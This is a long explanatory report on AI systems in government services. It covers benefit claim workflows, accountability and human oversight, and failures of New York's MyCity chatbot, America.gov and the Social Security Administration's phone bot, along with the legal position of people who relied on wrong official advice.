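# AI agents in public services: accountability, human oversight and failures in practice

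## How public services are delivered and where an AI agent fits in

Governments deliver benefits, tax refunds, licences and certificates through chains of administrative steps, many of which computers have handled for decades. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer in ordinary prose, are a recent addition. Their most visible use so far is the informational chatbot, which answers questions but cannot change a record or start a service. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can answer questions and also use tools, for example to look up a record or file a form. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on a survey in which 27 of 36 member countries reported using AI of some kind in public services, compared with 22 of 33 in the previous round. Germany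 and the United States did not take part.

AI agents are attractive partly because people find government hard to deal with. According to the OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* (2026), only 31% of people in member countries feel they could easily get public benefits if they needed them, and 28% think the application would be simple and quick. Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the learning, paperwork and stress involved in dealing with government. Much of this burden comes from needs that involve more than one agency, and the OECD notes that accountability for the whole process is unclear in these cases. An agent that works across agencies could take over some of the paperwork, but it could also carry one agency's mistake into another agency's decision.

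### One claim, from question to appeal

A shop worker with a child and a rented flat might want to claim a means-tested benefit, one that depends on her income and savings, after her employer cuts her hours. The details differ between countries, but the service workflow, meaning the steps from her first question to a possible appeal, usually follows roughly the same order.

She first asks whether someone who still has a job can claim at all. She may search a website, ring a helpline or ask a chatbot. A wrong answer at this point can be hard to find later, because a person who is told she does not qualify may never apply, and then there is no case file to check.

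If she does apply, the agency checks her identity through an online login or documents. It then gathers evidence about her earnings, savings, rent and the people she lives with, partly from her and partly from records kept by other bodies, such as the tax authority. An official may then decide whether she is eligible, or the agency may use an eligibility system, which is software that applies a programme's rules to a person's data and decides, or proposes, whether they qualify. The agency sends her a notice of the outcome and, if she qualifies, a payment. Without the reasons in the notice, she has little basis for challenging the decision if she thinks it is wrong.

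Her claim stays open after the first payment. Her hours may change again, or a partner may move in, so the agency runs later checks on whether the award is still right. Undeclared earnings, partners and savings account for over £6 in every £10 overpaid because of fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, according to *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the annual estimates from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). If a check goes against the shop worker, or if the original decision was wrong, she can appeal, often to the agency first and then to a tribunal or court.

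### What agencies share

A benefit agency rarely owns every part of this workflow. A part that several services or agencies use is called a shared component. The OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) lists the common ones: digital identity, core registers (the official records of people, businesses, addresses and land), systems for exchanging data, notifications, digital post, payments, and a single gateway for finding services. The shop worker may therefore log in through one body, have her circumstances confirmed from the records of a second and receive her money through a third. Agencies can also share eligibility software, which is not on the OECD's list, when several buy it from the same contractor.

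More than 80% of the countries in the OECD survey have a government-wide system for exchanging data, and a similar share have digital notifications. Three quarters have digital post and digital payments. But on average only 63% of public institutions are linked to their national data system, which limits what an AI agent can reach. Where the link is missing, claimants still have to take documents from one office to another.

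The argument for sharing data is strong. Under the once-only principle, the state collects a fact from a person once and reuses it, so the shop worker does not have to prove her address to three offices. But an error in her address then reaches all three offices, and the agency that acts on it may have no power to correct it.

### Four kinds of software

Officials, vendors and researchers use "AI" for very different programs, and the differences affect who can find and fix an error. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these programs into five classes. In hand-coded systems, people write the rules. "Glass-box" systems learn rules from data that experts can still inspect, while "black-box" systems learn rules that are hard to inspect. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, learn broadly before anyone adapts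 them to a task, and agentic systems take actions. Four classes are enough to follow a benefit claim, because the glass-box and black-box models that agencies use to score people can be grouped as statistical risk models.

Fixed-rule software is the oldest kind and still makes or proposes many eligibility decisions. Rystrøm and colleagues cite three public benefits platforms as examples: Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN. These systems typically failed because programmers had coded rules wrongly or because the software distorted the policy behind it. Even a rule that people can read may be unfair. For example, a rule that refuses anyone who has been out of work for more than six months looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. When thousands of rules interact, nobody can keep all of them in mind.

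A statistical risk model learns from past cases which features tended to accompany fraud, error or harm, and gives each new case a score. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, uses logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, on old child welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. Auditors can look up which variables raise a score, whereas with a more complex model they can only enter cases and observe the scores. With either kind of model, a high score means that the shop worker's claim resembles earlier claims that turned out badly, but it doesn't establish that she has broken a rule.

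GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the British government's app that gives information. It makes no decisions and takes no actions for users, according to its official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025. The software converts a question into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to find the closest passages in a store of official pages. It passes those passages to a language model with an instruction to answer only from them, and the model writes a reply with links to the pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It can fail by fetching the wrong passage or by misstating the right one. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, an analysis of logs from a system of this type, Kowalczyk found that answering straight away can also mean misreading what the user needs before the search begins.

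An agent works through several steps towards a goal. *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), gives the hypothetical example of renewing a business licence. An agent could fetch the registry entry, review the inspection records, spot inconsistencies and pass on to an official only the cases that need judgement. Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a hand-coded chatbot, is moving in that direction. The IDB reports that it connects AI assistants across more than 18 government organisations. Rystrøm and colleagues describe using it to coordinate different agencies' agents as a long-term vision.

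At each step of the shop worker's claim, the four kinds can do different things, provided the agency gives them the access:

| Step | Fixed-rule software | Statistical risk model | Informational chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Runs a menu or benefit calculator | Little use | Explains the rules from official pages | Explains the rules and opens a claim |
| Identity check | Compares details with a register | Scores a login for signs of impersonation | Explains how to log in | Calls the identity service and continues or stops |
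| Evidence | Imports earnings data, rejects incomplete forms | Flags unusual claims | Lists the documents she needs | Fetches records and asks her for what is missing |
| Eligibility decision | Applies the coded rules | Ranks claims for closer checking | Describes the rules in general terms | Runs the eligibility system or drafts a decision |
| Notice | Fills in a standard letter | Little use | Explains terms in the letter | Writes and sends the letter |
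| Payment | Calculates and schedules the amount | Flags unusual payments | Explains payment dates | Instructs the payment system |
| Later checks | Matches her data against other registers | Selects claims for investigation | Explains which changes to report | Collects records and writes to her about them |
| Appeal | Tracks deadlines | Little use | Explains how to appeal | Files the appeal or assembles the case papers |

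The kinds can also be combined. An agent handling the claim can call the fixed-rule eligibility system and pass on the result instead of working out entitlement from the text of the law. That is probably safer, because someone can rerun the coded rules later and get the same answer. But it makes the source of a mistake harder to find, because the shop worker sees only one reply, whether the agent misunderstood what she wrote about her rent, the register holds an old address, or the rules contain a bug.

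### Who has to answer for a mistake

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than "accountability" as a general word for good government, which is how people often use it, and an observer can check whether such a relationship exists. For any failure in a public service, one can then ask who has to explain what, to whom, and with what possible consequences.

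Suppose the shop worker's payments stop because of a wrong record. If she appeals, the agency has to explain that one decision to a tribunal, which can overturn it. A national auditor asks about the accuracy of all the payments together. Parliament may question the minister about the policy, and a newspaper may question anyone. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies its own standards and may reach its own verdict, so a department can satisfy its auditor and still lose in court.

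Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or a non-binding finding by an ombudsman. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, since that separates being held to account from merely giving out information. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. For example, the public record of GOV.UK Chat lists the model the tool uses and the risks its makers see. This is useful to a forum, but publishing it does not oblige an official to defend the tool in front of one.

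The opposite difficulty, many hands, arises when a forum cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways to deal with it: the forum can hold responsible the organisation as a body, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual for their own part. Courts often choose the organisation, which saves them from tracing who did what inside it. An AI agent adds more parties to trace. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that responsibility for a general-purpose model is spread over its developer, the platform that runs it and the agency that deploys it, each with only partial control. The accountable actor must still be a person or an organisation, because the model cannot take their place. It will produce a reason for a decision if asked, but that reason may not reflect what actually led to the outcome, and the model cannot be sanctioned if the reason is bad.

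Even a working forum can pass the same judgement for decades. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), qualified his opinion on the DWP's 2024–25 accounts because of the level of fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension. According to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, this was the 37th year with such a formal finding against the department. Bovens remarks that auditors can usually expose a problem but have to leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

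### Where a person can step in

Accountability in this sense mostly concerns what has already happened. Human oversight is a person's power and practical ability to understand, correct or stop what an automated system does. An agency can provide for it before launch, during a case or afterwards.

The earliest chance for human oversight is approval before launch. Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before they deploy an automated decision system. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before deployment, and 12 have internal review committees. Reviewers at this stage see a design and some test results, but not the shop worker's file or the odd combination of facts in it that no tester thought of.

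In prior review, a person checks each case before the decision takes effect. This arrangement protects claimants the most, since an official can catch a mistake before it causes a claimant to miss a rent payment. It is also the most expensive, and it works only if the official has the time and information to disagree. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, give reason to doubt that officials check every case they sign.

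Live monitoring means watching the system while it runs. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that automated checks flag possible safety and quality problems for people to look at. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if someone relies on it, but an agent may already have sent a letter or changed a record by the time monitoring detects the problem. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that agents need supervision during operation, with the means to intervene, and that evaluation afterwards is not enough.

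In later review, a person checks cases after the decision has taken effect, by sampling, on complaint or on appeal. The American food benefit SNAP uses sampling on a large scale. States together review 50,000 household files a year, federal officials re-check about half of those, and a state that finds an error has to repay the household or recover the money, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*, a news report on the programme's error figures. For fiscal year 2025, the Department of Agriculture put the national payment error rate at 10.62%, well above the 6% threshold set by Congress. The rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments (USDA, 2026). Sampling on this scale measures a programme's errors well, but it corrects only the sampled files unless officials also trace the causes. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, 11 audit government AI systems after deployment.

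An appeal is a later review that the claimant has to start herself. She must receive the notice, understand it, suspect a mistake and have the energy to appeal, often while going without the money in dispute. Eight of the 36 countries told the OECD that they have ways for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI in government. That figure excludes the ordinary tribunals and courts that hear benefit cases.

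Sometimes the citizen is the reviewer from the start. The "Human review" section of GOV.UK Chat's official record says that users can see which pages an answer came from and should check them. This is defensible for a tool that only gives information, though the person asking is often the least able to spot a mistake.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each of the six steps up to the payment (question, identity check, evidence, decision, notice, payment) is right 95% of the time, and that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a case is right throughout is then 0.95 multiplied by itself six times:

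0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

If a claim goes through six steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, about 73.5% of claims are right from start to finish. Of a million claims, about 265,000 contain at least one error. Raising each step's accuracy to 99% reduces that to about 59,000. Adding steps increases it, and an agent may take many small steps to handle what a claimant sees as a single request. With twenty steps at 95%, only about 36% of claims have no errors.

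The 95% figure is invented, and some of these errors would be harmless, like a misspelt street name in a letter. The DWP estimate that 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims were wrong in the financial year ending 2026 does not confirm the calculation, because most of the money overpaid was due to fraud. Overpayments due to fraud were 6.8% of spending, compared with 0.9% for errors by claimants and 0.8% for errors by officials.

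In practice, errors at different steps are also not independent, in large part because the steps share components. If a population register has the wrong date of birth for the shop worker's child, for example, the evidence is wrong, and so are the eligibility decision, the notice and the payment. Across the six steps, the share of faulty cases could be anywhere from 5%, if all the errors fell on the same people, to 30%, if they never overlapped. An agency can't work out the actual share from the accuracy of each step alone.

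Shared eligibility software can also produce the same error across many claimants. If errors occurred independently in a million cases, the number of faulty cases would nearly always be within about a thousand of 265,000. But one bad rule in shared software may have no effect for years and then, after an update, give the same wrong result to every tenant with one child. Last year's average error rate is a poor guide to this kind of fault. However, a reviewer who finds one such case and asks why it happened can lead the agency to all of them, which is not so when errors are scattered.

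Errors in the records behind the British State Pension have caused underpayments that are hard to detect. From 1978 to 2010, a scheme called Home Responsibilities Protection reduced the number of qualifying years that people caring for someone at home needed for a full basic pension. HMRC, the tax authority, maintains the scheme's records, and the DWP pays pensions based on them. Some people's records are missing years that should be there. The DWP attributes £6 in every £10 of the pension underpayments caused by faulty National Insurance records to errors of this type. An official or a program can apply the pension rules correctly to such a record and still pay too little.

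A reviewer who saw only the same record would agree with the result. Until the financial year ending 2022, the DWP's own accuracy checks on the State Pension covered only official error and used information the department already held, without contacting pensioners. When reviewers began to examine the full claim and speak to the pensioner, they found types of error that the earlier checks had missed. The DWP and HMRC now try to identify people whose records are missing caring years and invite them to apply for a correction, so correcting the record still depends on the pensioner replying.

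## New York's business chatbot and America.gov: official answers that were wrong or changed

New York City set up a chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about government rules, and the federal government set one up for the general public in 2026. New York's chatbot told people that they could do things the law forbids. The federal chatbot gave different answers to the same question within a day, and the public could not find out why.

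### The MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams launched New York's chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. Business owners could use it to check the city's rules at any hour. It ran on Microsoft's cloud AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, a follow-up to the investigation that first exposed the chatbot's errors.

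That investigation appeared on 29 March 2024. Reporters from The Markup, an American newsroom that covers technology, and THE CITY, a local one, had asked the chatbot about housing, employment and consumer rights. The news site Quartz reported that when asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot said they do not. But since 2008 New York City has forbidden landlords, with some exceptions, to reject tenants because of a lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance. A landlord who followed the answer would have broken the law, and a tenant who believed it might have given up on a flat unnecessarily.

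The chatbot also answered that a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits, and that an employer could take a share of workers' tips, which New York law forbids. It could not state the minimum wage. Days later, *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press report, added more examples. According to the chatbot, an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten as long as it assessed the damage and told customers. An employer in the middle of a dispute might well act on the answer about harassment, even if few restaurants would act on the one about cheese.

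These tests do not measure the chatbot's error rate, because the reporters chose questions on which a mistake would matter and published the failures. The chatbot may have answered most routine questions correctly. Still, the questions about tips, cash and the minimum wage were basic ones for the people it was meant to help.

Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. He argued that a city finds the faults in new technology by letting people use it. His chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map service that also made mistakes before it improved. The argument has some merit, because real users ask questions that no tester thinks of. But the city had told business owners that they could trust the chatbot, and a wrong answer could get them fined. A government can learn much of the same from a small group of users who know they are testing,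 as Britain did with GOV.UK Chat. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called Adams's approach reckless. Los Angeles had been more cautious. Its chatbots did not use language models, and staff closely curated their content.

The city strengthened the warning on the page, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. The chatbot was still online in January 2026, when the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a budget gap of $12 billion. At a press conference, Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and said he would end it. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build, and its running costs were unclear, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down.

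Adams had to explain the chatbot to reporters, but they could not make him withdraw it, and it stayed up for 22 months after their first story. The reporting had an effect only after an election, when a member of Mamdani's transition team saw the coverage and suggested scrapping the chatbot to save money. Neither administration appears to have tried to find the people who had acted on its wrong answers.

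### How official pages can produce a wrong answer

A Microsoft spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company was working with the city to ground the chatbot's answers in official documentation. Grounding usually means retrieving passages from a store of official pages, as GOV.UK Chat does. The reply can still be wrong even if every page is accurate. It is unclear exactly what went wrong in New York, because the reporters saw only the answers, not the passages they were based on.

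One possibility is that the right page was missing. The city advertised a collection of business pages, and a landlord's duties towards tenants with vouchers may appear elsewhere, such as on a page about housing or human rights. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may fall back on what it learned in training, which mostly concerns the country as a whole. In 2024, shops in much of the United States could refuse cash, and federal law generally did not stop landlords from refusing vouchers, so two of the answers that were wrong in New York would have been right in many other places. This suggests that the model used general knowledge instead of the local rule, but it does not explain the answer about tips, because federal law also forbids employers to keep workers' tips.

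The search can also pick the wrong page, because closeness in meaning mostly reflects a shared topic. A page on how landlords enrol in a voucher programme is close to the question of whether they must accept vouchers but does not answer it. Engineers usually split long pages into shorter passages before storing them, so if a rule is in one passage and its exception is in the next, the model may receive only the rule.

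A language model generates its reply word by word from probabilities, even when it has been given the right passages. Instructing it to use only the official text makes a faithful answer more likely but does not guarantee one, and the same question can produce different answers. A tenants' lawyer asked the New York chatbot whether tenants can withhold rent if their landlord does not make repairs, and it answered no. When The Markup asked the same question twice, in the same words, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer received. The differences could be due to chance or to changes the city was making at the time.

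The official pages may themselves be less exact than the law. *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examined this problem before agencies began using large language models. It studied the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The assistant asks a taxpayer a series of questions and then gives an answer, for example on whether an expense is deductible. Blank and Osofsky use "simplexity" to mean guidance that presents complicated law as if it were simple. Such guidance may leave out exceptions or state a disputed point as settled. Leaflets do this too, but Blank and Osofsky argue that an automated answer is more persuasive because it is personal, immediate and free of qualifications.

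The models available in 2026 are far more capable than the one the New York chatbot launched with, and they probably make fewer of the crude mistakes The Markup found. But better models will also repeat a simplified page more faithfully, so they do not solve the problem Blank and Osofsky describe.

### America.gov and its changing answers

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The site draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Users can also speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, or upload a letter from an agency and ask about it. Someone who wants to claim a Social Security retirement pension can find out how early she can apply, where to apply and what information she will need, but the site cannot file the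 claim for her. It runs on two language models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led its development, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

America.gov's restriction to providing information is meant to be temporary. Robles reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026) that Trump signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. From early 2027, users should be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there, which would make America.gov an AI agent. They might, for example, apply for a passport or enrol in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people.

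Reporters mostly tested America.gov on politics. On launch day the site answered that fraud had not changed the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent global warming comes largely from human emissions. Each answer contradicted something Trump had said or suggested. The answers began to change while he was still speaking at the launch event, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report. When asked about the election again, the site replied that it could not answer political questions. It gave the same reply when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

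The next day the answers varied between users. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (2026), the Axios reporter Avery Lotz describes asking at about 9.15 a.m. who had won the 2020 election and getting a refusal. A colleague in New Jersey also got refusals, while another in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. By the time Axios published the story that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again. The site still answered some politically sensitive questions. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price statistics.

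The subtitle of Legum's article says that someone censored the chatbot within hours of its launch. Lotz is more careful and lists several possible causes. Officials may have changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives along with each question. The two models may treat the same question differently. A question about an election may also be so close to the boundary of what counts as political that the outcome depends partly on chance and on the wording. The site may also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours.

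Stored answers can explain why two people saw different things soon after a change, but a two-hour gap is too short to explain variation over a day and a half. Chance and the mix of models could produce that variation without any human decision. The change during the launch event is harder to attribute to chance, because several related questions began to get the same new refusal at about the same time. An edited system prompt would explain that change well, but the reports do not prove that anyone edited it. The White House told Axios only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate and reliable information.

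A claimant would find a change like this much harder to notice. Thousands of people asked about the 2020 election and compared their answers, but someone who asks whether she can get a disability benefit while working part-time will probably ask once and alone. There seem to be no published tests of the site's answers on benefits. The closest is Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), in which a doctor asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and got both right and wrong answers. Researchers could test its answers on benefits by writing questions that the regulations settle and asking each one many times, in different words and on different days. This would measure both accuracy and consistency.

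### Who can change an answer, and who keeps a record

At least three groups can change what America.gov tells people. The officials or contractors who control the system prompt can limit the topics it discusses. Google and SpaceXAI can update their models. Any agency whose pages are among the 29,000 sources can rewrite them. In November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on vaccines and autism to cast doubt on the established finding that vaccines do not cause autism. A chatbot that accurately repeats such a page will give a wrong answer and cite an official source for it.

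A federal agency that changes a regulation must publish the new text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so a lawyer can establish what the rule was on a given day. An agency can change a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that shape its answers, within minutes and without public notice. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other federal agencies, did not immediately reply when Axios asked about America.gov's guardrails, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions.

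To find out why someone got a particular answer, an investigator would need the question, the reply, the time, the model version, the system prompt and the passages the search found. It is unclear whether the government keeps all of this for America.gov. Guidance that the National Archives issued in August 2026 leaves agencies some room to decide. According to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026), using AI does not automatically create a federal record, and no single approach suits every case.

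Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they do not create records of how they use AI. Their subject is civil servants' prompts, but the point applies at least as strongly to a service that answers the public. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) goes further, arguing that the public is entitled to know the prompts, data and programming behind a chatbot's output, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to make a policy. The risk that publishing the full system prompt would help people to get round its safeguards is a reason to withhold some details, but hardly a reason not to keep the record or to hide it from an auditor.

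A record kept by the government would also help little if a user cannot show which conversation was hers. America.gov does not require an account or proof of identity, so people can ask about a debt or an illness without giving their name. But a user who may later need to prove what she read has to save a copy herself. Much of the public evidence about both chatbots consists of screenshots that users and reporters happened to take.

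### What happens to someone who follows wrong advice

Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small business services, discussed this risk on a panel in March 2024. He mentioned a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misled a customer about refunds, and said, "That can't happen to government." He seems to have meant that a government must not lose people's trust in this way. American courts seldom hold a government to its mistaken advice, so the remark is also nearly right as a statement of law.

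The Air Canada case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

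In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether in a chatbot or on an ordinary page, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple and would apply to many businesses.

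Americans who want to hold the government to a statement usually have to plead estoppel, arguing that the government may not go back on the statement because they reasonably relied on it and would be harmed as a result. *Schweiker v. Hansen*, a 1981 US Supreme Court case, shows how little this helps. Ann Hansen asked a Social Security Administration employee whether she qualified for a benefit for certain mothers. He wrongly told her that she did not, and he failed to advise her to apply in writing, as the agency's manual instructed. She applied about a year later, after learning that she did qualify, and asked for the payments she had missed. The Court ruled for the agency because the law required a written application for the benefit. A claimant wrongly turned away by a chatbot today would be in much the same position.

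In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that no court can order the Treasury to pay a benefit that a statute does not authorise, even if an official gave the claimant wrong information. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing payments. They told him a rule that Congress had already changed, and he lost nearly $4,000 because he earned more than the new rule allowed. The Court left open whether the government could ever be bound by its officials' wrong statements, a doctrine called estoppel. But it noted that it had reversed every lower court's finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

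New York's highest court is similarly strict with people who rely on the city's mistakes. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had granted a permit for a building taller than the zoning rules allowed. The court let the city revoke the permit for the extra floors after the developer had built them, partly because the developer could have discovered the correct limit. A chatbot's reply is very unlikely to bind the city when even a building permit issued in error did not.

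The main argument for this rule is that legislatures make the law, and an official's mistake should not change it. Otherwise, a chatbot error could create an entitlement for everyone who happened to ask the right question. In *Richmond*, the Court also worried that liability would lead agencies to give out less information. But the rule leaves the person who asked to bear the loss, although the government is much better placed to prevent the error and spread its cost.

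Courts are somewhat more willing to protect people from punishment. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not convict people for refusing to answer questions when its own officials had told them they were entitled to refuse. A New York restaurant owner facing a fine over tips might make a similar argument about the chatbot. He would have to show that relying on it was reasonable, and even then he would probably owe his staff the money. A rule that protected only the chatbot's users would not help the waiter who lost the tips, because she had never used it.

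Blank and Osofsky argue in a later article, *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2022), that the same problem in tax law divides people by income. Wealthier taxpayers have advisers who read the statutes and regulations, and can often avoid a penalty by showing that they relied on professional advice. People who cannot afford an adviser depend on the IRS's free, simplified explanations, which protect them less if the guidance is wrong.

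### What a disclaimer can do

New York's chatbot carried a warning from early on that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the investigation, the city labelled it a beta (test) product and told users to check answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. Users later had to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking anything. America.gov also advises people to double-check important information.

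There is a reasonable case for such warnings, which tell users something true about the tool and are easy to add. Human officials make mistakes too, as Hansen and Richmond learned, and without a chatbot, someone who cannot reach an official may have to guess. If a chatbot is usually right and links to its sources, a warning lets the agency offer that help without promising more than it can deliver.

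But the same warning applies to right and wrong answers, so it cannot help users tell them apart. To check an answer, the user has to find the relevant passage on an official page and understand it, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. New York also gave users conflicting messages. The city advertised the information as trusted, and when The Markup asked the chatbot, after the stronger warning had appeared, whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning was on the surrounding page, and the model may never have received it.

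A disclaimer also adds little to an American agency's protection against claims for money, because estoppel would rarely succeed anyway. It could matter more when the government wants to punish someone who followed the chatbot's advice. Reasonable reliance is one of the few defences that person has, and a prominent warning makes it harder to argue.

Besides warning users, an agency could show the source sentence and the date of the page beside each answer, and refer questions with serious consequences to a member of staff. It could also let users download a dated copy of the conversation and, where the law allows, waive penalties for anyone who followed a wrong answer in good faith. Such a waiver would avoid the obstacle in *Richmond* because it would not require paying a benefit without legal authority. It would not help the waiter or a tenant whom a landlord had turned away. They need the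 agency to correct the answer quickly and tell the people who received it, which is hard on a site without accounts.

Once America.gov can submit applications, the advice to double-check its replies will have to cover the forms it fills in as well. Users will need to see what the system has entered before a form goes to the agency, and they will need enough time and knowledge to notice a mistake.

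## The telephone agent of the US Social Security Administration

Callers have no links to follow, so an answer is harder for them to check than for users of America.gov. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 75 million people. Its national 800 number received about 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Since April 2025, software with a synthetic voice has been the first to answer calls to the number. The agency calls the software a bot and its human staff "agents", so a caller who wants a person has to say "agent".

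### What the bot does with a call

The bot asks how it can help and tries to recognise the request in the caller's reply. An SSA spokesman said in Government Executive's *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA’s use of AI* that the software matches the caller's words with frequently asked questions and does not generate the final response. It has stock answers to 74 questions, according to *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. The bot provides information, and an automated menu on the same phone line handles simple requests, such as a replacement Medicare card, a letter confirming a benefit or the status of a claim.

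During business hours, the caller can ask for an employee instead. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call back and tries up to three times. The agency cancels any callbacks that its staff have not made by the end of the day.

With stock answers, staff can check each answer in advance, and the bot cannot make up rules the way New York's chatbot did. But it can still give a correct answer to a question the caller didn't ask, and 74 answers cannot cover the details of each person's case.

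### An early launch and the first complaints

The SSA moved its national number to a new telephone platform in August 2024, under President Biden, and added the bot under President Trump. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under Biden, said in KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first. Other former officials, some of them anonymous, said the agency had tested the bot and judged it not ready. The article cites no test results, and the agency did not answer KFF's questions, so it is unclear how far short the bot fell.

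Later complaints fit the former officials' account. John McGing, a former SSA employee in Maryland, called to ask how his son could avoid overpayments, which the agency may later reclaim. The bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions and did not react when he pressed a key. He reached a person only after the bot seemed to malfunction. In June 2025, three Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders, an independent, wrote to the agency about reports that the bot answered questions callers had not asked and hung up before they had finished.

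AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called the number about 25 times for *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. On some calls the bot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and on others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a separate benefit for people with little money. A client of a legal-aid group in Philadelphia asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the bot replied with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships.

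AARP calls its test unscientific, and people who have bad calls are the most likely to complain, so these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at the Philadelphia group, said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. AARP's article attributes the improvement to generative AI that learns as it goes, which contradicts the agency's description. Better stock answers and better matching seem more likely causes, since the inspector general found that the agency used data from the new platform to improve its frequently asked questions.

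### How an hour on hold became 13 minutes

In June 2025, callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 64.5 minutes on average, but the agency published an "average speed of answer" of 13.3 minutes for that month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Both figures are correct, because the agency counts a caller who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes.

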